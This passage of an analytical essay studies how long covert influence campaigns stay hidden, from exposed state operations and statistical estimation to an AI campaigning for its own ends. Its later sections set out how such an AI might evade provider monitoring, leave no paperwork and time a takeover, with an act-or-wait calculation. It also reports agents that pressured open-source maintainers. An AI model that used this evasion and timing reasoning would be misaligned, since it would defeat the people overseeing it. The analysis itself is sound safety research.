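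| Operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | Internal | Three |

Seven out of nine is encouraging because it shows that an AI company can find campaigns without waiting for the public to notice them. Some discoveries also came early. The operators of the Malaysian platform registered their fake news site's domain on 10 May 2026, and Anthropic had removed their account by the end of August. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection, but Anthropic still connected the accounts.

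However, the nine cases are not a random sample. Anthropic chose them from the most notable and novel misuse it had identified, and it could only see campaigns that used Claude. The proportion also doesn't measure how many operations Anthropic's systems missed, since the table would look the same whether the company had caught seven out of ten operations on its own or seven out of a hundred.

The operation in the Central African Republic received the highest rating of any case in the table, and Anthropic needed outside help to find it. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station and told it to remove signs of AI writing. Listeners heard what seemed to be ordinary local news. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic linked the operator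 to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the activities of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, leader of the Wagner mercenary group.

The outside investigators had evidence that wasn't in the content. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that INPACT found invoices showing that Politology was paying for ChatGPT and Claude. As with the Congress for Cultural Freedom, investigators could trace the money even though the published material looked independent.

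### What staying hidden cost

If every campaign had to choose between reach and concealment, a well-hidden campaign would pose little threat. Secondary Infektion is the best evidence for such a trade-off. Its operators typically created an account, posted one article and abandoned the account within an hour. This made it hard for investigators to link one story to the next, but it also meant that each article came from an account with no followers.

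The operators spread their work thinly, leaving an average of about eight known items per platform over six years. Neither the individual companies nor anyone else saw much of the operation. Readers who came across the stories sometimes mocked them or called their writers Russian trolls. Nimmo and colleagues write that it "would be hard to envisage a less viral strategy."

The operation's one real success came shortly before the 2019 British general election, when its operators spread apparently genuine trade documents that became part of the national debate. Facebook had already found the first accounts by then, and Graphika soon exposed this effort too. The quick exposure fits the idea that reach attracts investigators, although by then they also knew what to look for.

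The pro-Western network's operators took less care to hide, but it reached few people and may have lasted for years because it was too obscure for anyone to investigate.

But the trade-off is much weaker when a campaign hides only its sponsor. The Congress for Cultural Freedom could publicise its magazines and conferences without revealing who paid for them. Many of its contributors held the views they expressed and did not know about the CIA's money, so readers could not have identified the source of the funding from their essays.

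Both operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used versions of this approach. Dark Clark's operators hired researchers in Latin America through an invented manager called Mia Clark, and the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many containing original research. In Bogus Bylines, seven fake journalists pitched real editors articles about the US-Iran conflict. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the fake journalists placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers.

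The Iranian operators also tried the more familiar method of posting batches of social media comments. OpenAI put the comments in Category Two and the articles in Category Four. The comparison is informative because the same people were working on the same subject over the same period. They got much further by borrowing a real publication's audience than by building their own with fake accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has seen this pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years.

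Reach is hard to measure, however, and operators have reasons to exaggerate it. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In October 2024 OpenAI put another operation in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges later research showing that these partnerships were probably fictional. Even when an outlet has a large audience, its individual articles may not. Johnson notes that the articles by the fake Iranian journalists often drew few comments or reactions.

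The xz attack avoided the trade-off in a different way, because Jia Tan only had to win over one maintainer. The campaign would rank among the least influential in the table by likes or followers, but it nearly gave the attackers access to a very large number of computers.

Concealment therefore removes most of a campaign's reach when the campaign depends on fake accounts with no established audience. The loss is much smaller when it can work through real staff, real publications or a single decision-maker. The idea that an influential campaign must attract attention is thus well supported for campaigns that rely on fake accounts, but poorly supported for the others.

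### Why exposed cases make campaigns look short

Averaging the nine durations in the first table would not give a sensible estimate of how long campaigns usually stay hidden. The table includes Secondary Infektion and the Congress for Cultural Freedom because they stayed hidden for so long, which pushes the average up, while the recent cases push it down.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a researcher lists all the exposed campaigns that began in 2025 or 2026. No campaign on the list can have been hidden for more than two years. The list leaves out any campaign that began in 2025 but will not be exposed until 2031, and any that will never be found. Statisticians call this right truncation. It affects any young field, including the study of campaigns that use language models.

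The effect can be very large. In the table below, campaigns start at a steady rate over two years, and each faces a constant risk of exposure. The researcher sees only the campaigns exposed by the end of the two years.

| True average time hidden | Share exposed within the two years | Average time hidden on the researcher's list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 62% | 5.4 months |
| 50 months | 21% | 7.4 months |
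| 500 months | 2.4% | 7.9 months |

The averages on the list are nearly the same, even though the true averages differ by a factor of 50. When exposure is very rare, the average on the list approaches eight months, a third of the two-year period, however long campaigns really last. The researcher could use the first two columns to distinguish the situations, but can't observe either column because nobody knows how many campaigns began.

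The researcher can partly correct for this by weighting the campaigns. A campaign that took 20 months to expose could appear on the list only if it began in the first four months of the period. Such campaigns had a one-in-six chance of starting early enough, so each one on the list should count as six. A campaign that took four months to expose could have begun at any time in the first 20 months, so it should count as only 1.2. The weighting raises the estimated average, but it can't account for campaigns that stay hidden for more than two years, since the list contains none of them.

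Medical researchers face a milder problem when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Some patients are still alive when the study ends, but the researchers know who they are and can include the time they have survived so far. Hidden campaigns can't be included because no one studying them knows they exist. The Zurich experiment on Reddit might have stayed hidden if the team had not disclosed it.

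Most start dates are also too late. The first known activity is only the oldest trace anyone has found, and old traces disappear. Nimmo and colleagues think it highly likely that platforms had already deleted a significant part of Secondary Infektion's output, often because it broke their rules against spam. Dark Clark may also be older than March 2026. Its operators claimed credit for activities in Argentina that other investigators had previously linked to Politology, but this is weak evidence because they tend to exaggerate.

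The durations in the first table are therefore best treated as minimums for campaigns that someone found. They still show that a year of concealment is not unusual. The Burke Institute, Bogus Bylines and the 70 news sites all relied on an AI company that could read their requests, and all stayed out of public view for about a year or longer. An AI that needed only a few months to achieve its goal could do so before the public found out, even if it were as easy to catch as these operations were.

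### Estimating how many campaigns nobody found

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of hidden campaigns by comparing what different observers have found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another batch and see how many have marks. If hardly any do, the lake must contain many more fish than they caught the first time.

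Suppose that observer A finds 40 influence operations and observer B finds 30, and that 12 operations are on both lists. The calculation has four steps:

1. B found 12 of A's 40 operations, or 30 percent.
2. If A's operations were neither easier nor harder for B to find than any others, B found about 30 percent of all operations.
3. B found 30 operations, so the total is about 30/0.3 = 100.
4. Together the observers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, which leaves 42 that neither has seen.

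If two observers find a and b operations, with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m. This estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. Even if all the assumptions hold, an overlap of 12 is reasonably compatible with a true total of about 75 to 150.

The second step is the doubtful one, because observers of influence operations often help each other. Anthropic looked into the Kenyan campaign because OpenAI had told it about related activity. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta acted against accounts connected with the Burke Institute after reviewing information from OpenAI. This cooperation helps catch campaigns, but it makes two observers' lists overlap more than if they had worked separately.

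Suppose six of the 12 shared operations are on B's list only because A tipped B off. Without the tips, B would have found 24 operations, six of which A had also found. The estimated total would then be 40 × 24/6 = 160. The observers would still know about 58 operations, but the estimated number unseen would rise from 42 to 102.

The estimate can be too low even if the observers never speak to each other. If both look for similar signs, they will tend to find the same conspicuous campaigns and miss the same stealthy ones. The next table gives a hypothetical example with 250 campaigns, in which the two observers work independently but both find the conspicuous ones much more easily.

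| Type of operation | Number running | Found by A | Found by B | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 28 | 21 | 11.8 |
| Stealthy | 200 | 12 | 9 | 0.5 |
| All | 250 | 40 | 30 | 12.3 |

There are 250 operations in this case, but the two observers again have lists of 40 and 30 with about 12 in common, so they would again estimate a total of about 100. They have missed 192 operations, not the 42 their estimate implies. A's list consists mostly of conspicuous operations, and B found 42 percent of those but only 4.5 percent of the stealthy ones. The share of A's list that B found therefore greatly overstates the share of all operations that B found. This is the mixed-risk model with two observers in place of a series of months.

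If neither observer could detect the stealthy operations at all, the estimate would be the same whether there were ten of them or ten thousand. AI companies might be unable to detect campaigns that run language models on their own computers. Two companies that compared their lists would be estimating only the number of campaigns that use hosted models, and could easily mistake that number for the total.

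Other errors make the estimate too high. If A watches mainly Russian operations and B watches mainly Chinese ones, they will have few in common however thorough they are. The estimate will also be too high if they fail to realise that two names refer to one operation. OpenAI could not determine whether the organisation behind Dark Clark was Politology. If it was, a list naming Dark Clark and a list naming Politology might have an operation in common that nobody would count as shared.

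Useful data would come from observers who use different evidence, work separately and agree on what counts as one operation. OpenAI gives a small example in its report on the Chinese campaigns against American technology policy. X appears to have suspended all the accounts in two connected clusters that had quoted a particular post, independently of OpenAI's assessment. The platform and the AI company therefore seem to have identified the same accounts without a tip. But these were a handful of accounts in one operation, and a reliable estimate would need such comparisons for dozens of operations, including those that only one side had found.

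Until someone publishes data like these, any estimate of the number of unseen campaigns is a guess. I expect the estimates to be too low more often than too high, because campaigns that escape one observer are usually run with precautions that also work against others.

### Campaigns that continue after exposure

The date of exposure is also a poor guide to when a campaign ends. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began by May 2022, imitated the websites of news outlets including *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*. The research group EU DisinfoLab described it publicly that September, and Meta removed a large network of its accounts and pages. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned people and organisations involved in it. The campaign was still running in September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of its web domains, and researchers kept finding new material afterwards.

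Doppelganger was therefore hidden for about four months and active for at least 28. Investigators exposed it faster than any other campaign in the first table, but its operators depended less on secrecy than this suggests. Someone who sees a fake article in a social media feed may never have heard of the investigation, and the operators could cheaply replace a lost domain or account.

Other operations survived exposure in weaker forms. Secondary Infektion sharply reduced its output after May 2019, and some of its later stories never appeared in English, but it was still posting in early 2020. When *Unheard Voice* was published, the pro-Western accounts aimed at Central Asia were still active on Telegram and two Russian social networks, although the American platforms had removed most of their counterparts. The Burke Institute's website continued to publish. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that after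 OpenAI pointed out an article credited to the wrong person, the site changed the credit to one of its real authors.

Exposure ended the xz attack. Maintainers and software distributors removed the backdoored versions, and the Jia Tan identity became useless. The attackers could have opened another email account in minutes, but they would have needed years to earn the same position in another project. Exposure can do the most damage to a campaign that depends on something its operators cannot quickly replace, such as a particular person's trust.

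## Adjusting the estimate for an AI that campaigns for its own ends

People directed every campaign of weeks or longer that investigators have exposed, including Doppelganger, Secondary Infektion, the xz attack and those in which ChatGPT or Claude wrote much of the material. Any estimate of how long an AI with its own aims would stay hidden therefore has to start from these human cases and allow for the differences. Some differences would make an AI easier to catch than a human team, but others would remove the traces that gave the human teams away.

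### Agents that run campaigns for people

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that AI agents had run influence campaigns with little human help. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms were behind the campaigns. They altered Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and change, to get past safeguards. The agents then opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials described this as one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

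One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek says that this was defensive research and that the company does not run influence campaigns. He says IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to the AI agents, but only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments did little to increase engagement. Sellek had a reason to play down the results, but Israelinfo's *NYT*, a Russian-language summary, also calls these first attempts "still crude".

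US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to the groups behind them. The agencies have sources that platforms and university researchers lack, so their success is weak evidence that platforms or researchers would have caught the agents.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes networks that Meta found and removed using their behaviour, technical clues and the links between accounts, and it concludes that these methods still work against operations that use AI. For example, Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to an influence-for-hire network in Israel. The network used software to write comments that suited the posts they appeared under, but however natural the comments sounded, the commenting accounts were still connected to the main accounts they existed to promote.

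Meta also removed 35 accounts run from Iran that posed as American activists, students and designers and had about 79,400 followers on Instagram. The operators messaged politicians and news outlets to propose working together, but none of the attempts succeeded, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). AI made only some of the network's content. Meta now finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, so AI use alone no longer distinguishes one campaign from another.

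Meta's confidence in its detectors is based mainly on campaigns in which AI produced material and people made the decisions. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale", and it expects defenders to lose their advantage eventually.

### Plans kept in memory files

A language model does not normally remember earlier sessions, but software can save notes in a file and load them each time. Unlike a human conspirator, who can keep a plan in their head, an AI that relies on such a file has to leave its plan where somebody might read it.

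Anthropic describes two human-directed operations that depended on such files. It links the first, which it labels GTG-84002, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One person used Claude through a private platform, under a persona called Deadshot. In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave Claude the mission of helping to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude also drafted testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates.

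The second operation, GTG-84006, supported the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Several people shared one agent, and each of their workspaces had its own long-term memory. Over time they added lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing every session. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an AI. A human committee still approved the operation's output.

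The files that made these operations efficient were also unusually good evidence. The file in GTG-84002 contained the campaign's aim and the names of the senior officials who were to receive the work. Nobody investigating Jia Tan has had anything comparable. If a misaligned AI kept similar notes about its own aims, they would be strong evidence that it was pursuing a project rather than just malfunctioning.

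However, an AI could keep notes that look harmless. A good assistant would record that "the finance director prefers short summaries and worries about costs", and a manipulative one would need the same information. Some campaigns would need no notes. If training had left a model with a lasting preference for less supervision, every copy could bias its advice the same way in every conversation without remembering other conversations. Orlando and colleagues' simulations suggest that this could work, since agents that knew only their shared goal still mostly reposted one another.

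A provider's logs are a second record of the plan, because the model has to receive its notes to use them. Anthropic could read what Claude received from the Deadshot persona even though the operator hosted it elsewhere. But Anthropic could not follow either operation once the material left Claude.

### Copies that investigators can question

Copies of the same model tend to share mistakes and habits. If investigators worked out what gave one copy away, they might catch all the copies in a campaign run by a thousand of them, whereas a human campaign can lose one careless employee and carry on. In GTG-84006, the operators applied one set of working rules in every workspace, and Anthropic builds detectors around patterns of this kind once it has found an operation.

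This advantage is smaller than it looks because honest copies of the model share many of the same habits. If a popular model overuses a certain phrase, investigators who find the phrase in a suspicious email learn which model wrote it, but not whether it was part of a campaign. They need a habit specific to the campaign, such as favoring the same outcome whenever supervision comes up.

Copies also let researchers put a model back in an earlier situation and watch what it does under slightly different conditions. That is impossible with a person, such as Jia Tan in October 2021. Järviniemi and colleagues reran Mythos 5 in this way after the model attacked an open-source project, and found that the behaviour recurred. A company that suspected its assistant of slanting advice could ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only whether the answer affected the AI's own freedom. The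 test would not depend on luck or an informant, though it might fail if the model recognised it as a test.

An AI acting outside its operator's control would also need accounts, money and computing, and would leave traces when it obtained them. It might avoid some of these traces by buying accounts that others had already made. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell later as accounts with some history. An investigator who looked up when and where such an account was created would learn about the seller, although the payment might still lead to the buyer. IntelEye's experience suggests that bought accounts are also unreliable. An assistant that people already use has fewer of these problems because its operator pays for the computing and its users come to it.

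### Traces an AI would not leave

Human organisations reveal themselves through their paperwork, as Dark Clark did through its staff reports and Politology through its invoices. In another of Anthropic's cases, Iranian operators told Claude where they worked. An AI acting alone would have no payroll and no superior expecting progress reports. It would also have no colleagues who might confess, so the risk that Grimes tried to measure would not apply unless the AI recruited people who understood what they were helping with.

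Human campaigns also have deadlines. Several of the operations in Anthropic's report were timed to elections, and a campaign that must move voters by a fixed date has to publish a lot in a short time, which makes it easier to find, like the loud campaigns in the Telegram test. An AI that wanted less supervision might have no date to meet, though that doesn't tell us whether it would choose to go slowly.

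The campaigns built on downloaded models removed a third source of evidence, because no AI company could read the requests. Using downloaded models would have hidden the Burke Institute, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines from the company that exposed them. To avoid its developer's monitoring, a model that exists only on the developer's computers would have to copy itself elsewhere or pass the work to another model, and either step would create new traces.

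The largest gap concerns ordinary conversations. An assistant that gives slanted advice under its own name has no false identity and no network of accounts, so it falls outside the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A widely used assistant would not need the 34 Reddit accounts and invented life stories that the Zurich researchers used to argue with strangers, because people already ask for its opinion.

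How hard an AI campaign would be to find therefore depends heavily on where the AI runs and how it reaches people.

| Type of campaign | What social platforms can see | What the AI's provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model using fake accounts | Logins, timing, links between accounts | Requests, drafts and any notes the model loads |
| Downloaded model using fake accounts | Logins, timing, links between accounts | Nothing |
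| Hosted assistant slanting ordinary conversations | Nothing | Every conversation |

The first kind should be easier to catch than a similar human campaign, provided the two companies share what they know. With the second, investigators would have neither the provider's evidence nor leaks from human participants, so it could well stay hidden longer than the human campaigns, which often went undetected for a year or more. With the third, slanted conversations, one company holds a complete record, but no single item in it need look suspicious, and the company would have to look for a serious fault in its own product. This kind poses the greatest risk of long concealment, and the historical durations are least useful for estimating that risk.

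### An agent that put pressure on a maintainer

An AI that campaigned for its own ends would have to try to influence people without being told to. Mythos 5 did this to an open-source maintainer in July 2026. Another agent had pressured a different maintainer five months earlier, in a less sophisticated way.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small change to make the software faster. The account belonged to an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on their own. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh closed the request and the account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

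The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account of what the agent had been told:

- Find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and reply to comments.
- Set up a website and blog often about the work.
- Handle replies without asking for help ("you respond, dont ask me").

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality called it a programming god and encouraged it to have strong opinions and not back down. The file did not call for attacks on people, and one of its few firm rules was against behaving obnoxiously. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had first appeared or changed.

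Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 percent. The timing supports the first explanation. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, the agent published its attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. It had also researched and written the post faster than a person could have. But the operator was anonymous, had a reason to minimise their part and produced no private logs. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single provider saw everything the agent did. Seventy-five percent seems about right when the only witness to the instructions is the operator, who might be to blame.

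The agent had a coding task, and when a person stood in the way, it tried to pressure them by attacking their reputation. If the operator was telling the truth, nobody had given the agent a political aim or a desire for power. Mythos 5 was also trying to complete a task. The two cases make it more plausible that agents will use influence as a means to some other end, as a power-seeking AI presumably would.

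Cases like MJ Rathbun's are weaker evidence about detection. The agent made no attempt to hide, and it sent Shambaugh the link to its post. A polite private message that played on a tired volunteer's guilt might have worked better, and probably nobody would have written about it.

### How many mistakes a campaign can afford

If the hopeful argument is right, we would expect clumsy attempts like these from weaker systems. To see how long such failures might continue, suppose each step of a campaign has a small chance, s, of a mistake that exposes the whole campaign. If the steps are independent, the constant-risk formula applies with steps in place of months, so the chance of exposure over n steps is 1 − (1 − s)^n.

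A campaign of 2,000 steps would take about three months at 22 steps a day. If s, the chance that any one step exposes the campaign, is 0.1 percent, the chance of exposure over the whole campaign is 86 percent, but it falls to 2 percent if s is 0.001 percent.

| Chance of an exposing mistake per step | 200 steps | 2,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
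| 0.001% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

When s is small, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on n times s, the expected number of exposing mistakes. Exposure is likely when that product is 2 and rare when it is 0.02. A long campaign is therefore likely to be exposed only if the AI makes such mistakes often enough for one to occur during it.

This implies that failures would be visible for only a limited period. Suppose the mistake rate per step starts at 0.1 percent and halves every six months as AI systems improve. The chance of exposing a 2,000-step campaign would fall from 86 percent to 39 percent after one year, 12 percent after two and 3 percent after three. If the rate halved every three months, the same decline would take 18 months. More persuasive systems might also need fewer steps, which would shorten the period further.

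The warning period also has a beginning, because an AI that exposed itself in one step out of a hundred would usually fail within days, before its actions looked like a plan. People would see a badly behaved bot, as many did in MJ Rathbun's case. The most useful warnings would come from systems that can sustain a recognisable campaign but still make mistakes that get them caught.

Many attempts would make a warning more likely, but it could come late. If campaigns ran one after another, each with an independent 2 percent chance of exposure, an average of about 50 would finish undetected before one was exposed.

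The value of s depends on the people watching as well as on the AI, because a mistake exposes the AI only if someone notices it and is believed. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 1 percent of its steps and people catch a tenth of them, so that s is 0.1 percent. If the AI improved until it made mistakes in only 0.2 percent of steps, people could keep s the same by catching half of them. After that, they could at most double the share they catch, while the AI's mistakes could keep getting rarer.

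Agents can also repair some mistakes before anyone acts on them. In one of the hacking operations that Anthropic disrupted, agents checked whether security products had recognised their malware and rebuilt it until it was no longer recognised. Lapses in persuasion are harder to repair, because a program can test malware against a scanner, but a colleague who becomes suspicious may not say so.

Present agents have little record of working unsupervised for long. The most autonomous hacking operations in Anthropic's report ran for hours or days at a time, and people still chose the targets. MJ Rathbun's run lasted 59 hours and the Mythos 5 attack lasted 34, and both agents drew attention within that time. These cases suggest that agents were still making conspicuous mistakes in 2026, but they can't be used to estimate s, because the record omits agents that influenced someone without being noticed.

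Measuring s directly would take a great many test steps. If an agent completes N steps without an exposing mistake, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of such mistakes is below about 3/N. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 clean steps, ruling out one above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, and ruling out one above 0.001 percent takes about 300,000. A developer's agents could therefore pass every ordinary reliability test, and the developer still wouldn't know whether a three-month campaign would almost certainly be exposed or almost certainly be missed.

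## Judging whether such an AI would act early enough to be caught

A high rate of exposing mistakes produces a warning only if the AI starts a campaign while it still makes them.

### Three thresholds

Whether there will be early failures depends on the order in which improving AI systems cross three thresholds:

- **Attempt:** a system first tries an influence campaign for its own ends.
- **Concealment:** it could probably keep such a campaign hidden until it finished.
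- **Power:** finishing a campaign would give it decisive power, meaning that people could no longer correct it or switch it off.

The table below follows a line of steadily improving systems that crosses three thresholds, at the start of years 2, 4 and 6. In this scenario, nobody acts on the failures.

| Order of thresholds | Year 1 | Years 2–3 | Years 4–5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, concealment, power | Nothing | Caught | Hidden campaigns | Takes power unseen |
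| Attempt, power, concealment | Nothing | Caught | Caught, or takes power | Takes power unseen |
| Power, attempt, concealment | Nothing | Nothing | Caught, or takes power | Takes power unseen |
| Concealment, attempt, power | Nothing | Nothing | Hidden campaigns | Takes power unseen |
| Attempt last, the others in either order | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Takes power unseen |

People will see premature failures only if an AI starts making attempts before it can conceal them. Even then, if the AI has already crossed the power threshold, the first failure they see could have been a catastrophe. If the AI can conceal its attempts before it starts making them, it might run campaigns for years before it could gain decisive power, and nobody would learn from them. The last row of the table describes the treacherous turn.

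Real thresholds are less sharp than this, because concealment has only some probability of working and different companies' models would cross the thresholds at different times. The concealment threshold also depends on the method. An assistant that slants ordinary conversations might cross it long before a system that needs a thousand fake accounts.

### Acting now or waiting

An AI that wants power has reasons not to wait too long. Its developer may retrain it or replace it with a model that has different aims, or a rival system may take power first. Acting now, even with a small chance of success, could therefore be better for it than waiting for a larger chance it may never get.

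Suppose investigators would catch 75 percent of campaigns launched now, and 20 percent of the rest would succeed. The chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percent. In two years, a more capable version of the system would have a 60 percent chance. Let r be the probability that the system is still running with its aims intact by then. If success is worth 1 to the system and every other outcome is worth 0, the two options are worth:

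- Act now: 0.05
- Wait: 0.60 × r

They are equal when r is 0.05/0.60, or about 8.3 percent.

| Chance of lasting two years with its aims intact (r) | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.12 | Wait |
| 8.3% | 0.05 | Either |
| 5% | 0.03 | Act now |

On these numbers, the system should wait unless it is about 92 percent sure that it will be replaced or changed. Such extreme pessimism may be realistic for an AI model. If the developer decides every six months whether to keep the system, it has to survive four decisions, and a chance of about 54 percent of surviving each one gives it about an 8.3 percent chance of surviving all four.

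Replacement matters less to an AI that, as in Bostrom's scenario, does not mind which system achieves its aims. Let h be the probability that a replacement would share its aims. Waiting is then worth 0.60 × (r + (1 − r)h). With r at 5 percent, the system should act now if h is zero but wait if h is above about 3.5 percent. Expecting to be replaced is therefore a strong reason to act early only if the system thinks its successors are very unlikely to share its aims.

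An AI can also misjudge its chance of success. With r at 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.12, so a system that knew its real chance was 5 percent would wait. If it mistakenly believed its chance was 15 percent, it would act, and investigators would catch it three times out of four. Early failures would therefore come mostly from systems with little to lose and from systems that overestimate their chances.

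All this assumes an AI that has stable aims and compares plans for achieving them. A system that manipulates people unintentionally while doing a task can fail early without comparing plans.

### How better detection can reduce the number of warnings

Detectability can prevent the warnings that the hopeful argument relies on it to produce. For the system with r at 5 percent, waiting is worth 0.03. If investigators catch a share d of campaigns, acting now is worth 0.20 × (1 − d), which equals 0.03 when d is 85 percent. At a detection rate of 80 percent, the system acts now, and investigators have an 80 percent chance of catching it. At 90 percent, the system waits if it knows the rate, so the chance of a warning drops to zero.

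The change is more gradual with many systems. Suppose there are 100, with the value of waiting spread evenly across them from 0 to 0.10.

| Detection rate | Systems that try | Exposed, on average | Succeed, on average | Systems that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 50 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 0.4 | 80 |

As detection improves, the number of exposures rises and then falls. Better detection is still worth having, because it cuts the number of successful early campaigns from 15 to fewer than one. But in the bottom row 80 systems are waiting, so the drop in exposures would be falsely reassuring.

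This deterrent effect depends on the AI knowing how good the detectors are, so a company that keeps its methods secret should catch more attempts but deter fewer. It also depends on the AI expecting to outgrow the detectors. Detectors that work equally well on weak and strong systems make every attempt less attractive but give the AI no extra reason to delay. Suppose that raising the detection rate from 75 to 90 percent cut the chance of success now from 5 to 2 percent, and cut the later chance in the same proportion, from 60 to 24 percent. For a system with r at 5 percent, waiting would be worth only 0.012, compared with 0.02 for acting now, so acting now would still be the better choice.

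An AI that wanted less supervision might change its method instead of waiting. If platforms became very good at finding networks of fake accounts, it would have more reason to rely on a few conversations with the people who set its permissions.

### The most overconfident system goes first

When many systems are waiting, the one that thinks it is ready soonest acts first. Suppose each system needs five years of preparation, and their estimates of that time average five years with a standard deviation of one year. The table gives the average time until the first attempt. In the last column, 90 percent of the variance in the estimates is shared across systems, as it might be among similar models.

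| Number of systems | First attempt, if errors are independent | First attempt, if errors are mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |

With 1,000 independent systems, the first attempt comes more than three years too soon, even though the typical system judges its readiness quite well.

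A bungled attempt of this kind could ruin the plans of more capable systems. Investigators would know what to look for, and companies would have a reason to inspect their other models. Systems that had been waiting would then expect to be found or retrained. In the earlier example, a fall in r from 20 to 5 percent is enough to make a waiting system act now, so one failed attempt could prompt several more. Most of those would also be premature, although some might come from systems that were nearly ready.

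This is a good argument if there are many different systems and they improve slowly. Fast progress weakens it. An overconfident system released today might plan to act in three years. If a model released next year needs only one year and judges this correctly, it will act first.

The last column of the table shows a different weakness. A thousand systems that share most of their errors start only about a year too soon on average, and they may all start too early or all start too late.

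### The dispute about similar systems

AI safety researchers debated in 2020 whether AI systems that are similar to one another would give any warning at all. The argument that they would not starts from the fact that training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it, so companies will run many copies of one model instead of training a new one for each job. Competitors will imitate a method that has already worked, and each model will help to build the next. The AI systems in use will therefore tend to be all well aligned or all misaligned. If they were all deceptive and their developers had missed it, they could cooperate, wait for the best moment and act together, with no isolated failure beforehand to alarm anyone.

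One objection was that similar methods need not produce similar aims, because companies give their models further training for very different jobs. The defenders replied that this training mostly adapts a general system to a particular task without changing its underlying aims, though neither side had much evidence.

A second objection was that a complete absence of warnings would require a sudden jump in ability. If AI systems improve gradually, there should be a period when they try to deceive people but do it badly. People tell small lies long before they could seize a country, and an AI might similarly trick a chief executive out of the company's money. The objectors also listed several ways a warning could arise. For example, a misaligned system might be incompetent and get caught, or it might try a plan it knew was unlikely to work because it was about to be replaced. Researchers might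 also demonstrate the misalignment. Similarity between systems would not obviously rule out any of these.

The most important reply distinguished three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over yet. Even if all three improved gradually, with no sudden jump, an AI that became good at deception and at judging its own strength before it was able to take over would not try until it was likely to succeed. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent grew gradually.

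These skills help explain the order of the thresholds. An AI that is good at deception reaches the concealment threshold sooner, and one that judges its own strength well does not reach the attempt threshold before the power threshold.

The participants eventually realised that they had used "warning shot" to mean different things. A strong warning shot is an AI that tries to take over and fails, while a weak one is an AI that causes visible harm by deceiving people for some smaller purpose. One researcher who expected gradual progress put the chance of an incident on the scale of embezzlement at 90 percent, of something much worse, such as an AI secretly blowing up a rival's building, at 60 percent, and of a failed takeover at only 20 percent. These odds assumed that developers had not solved the problem before AI systems capable of such things were doing a lot of the world's work. Others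 expected no warning about deception at all, and the two camps seemed to disagree about how much caution a weak warning would cause.

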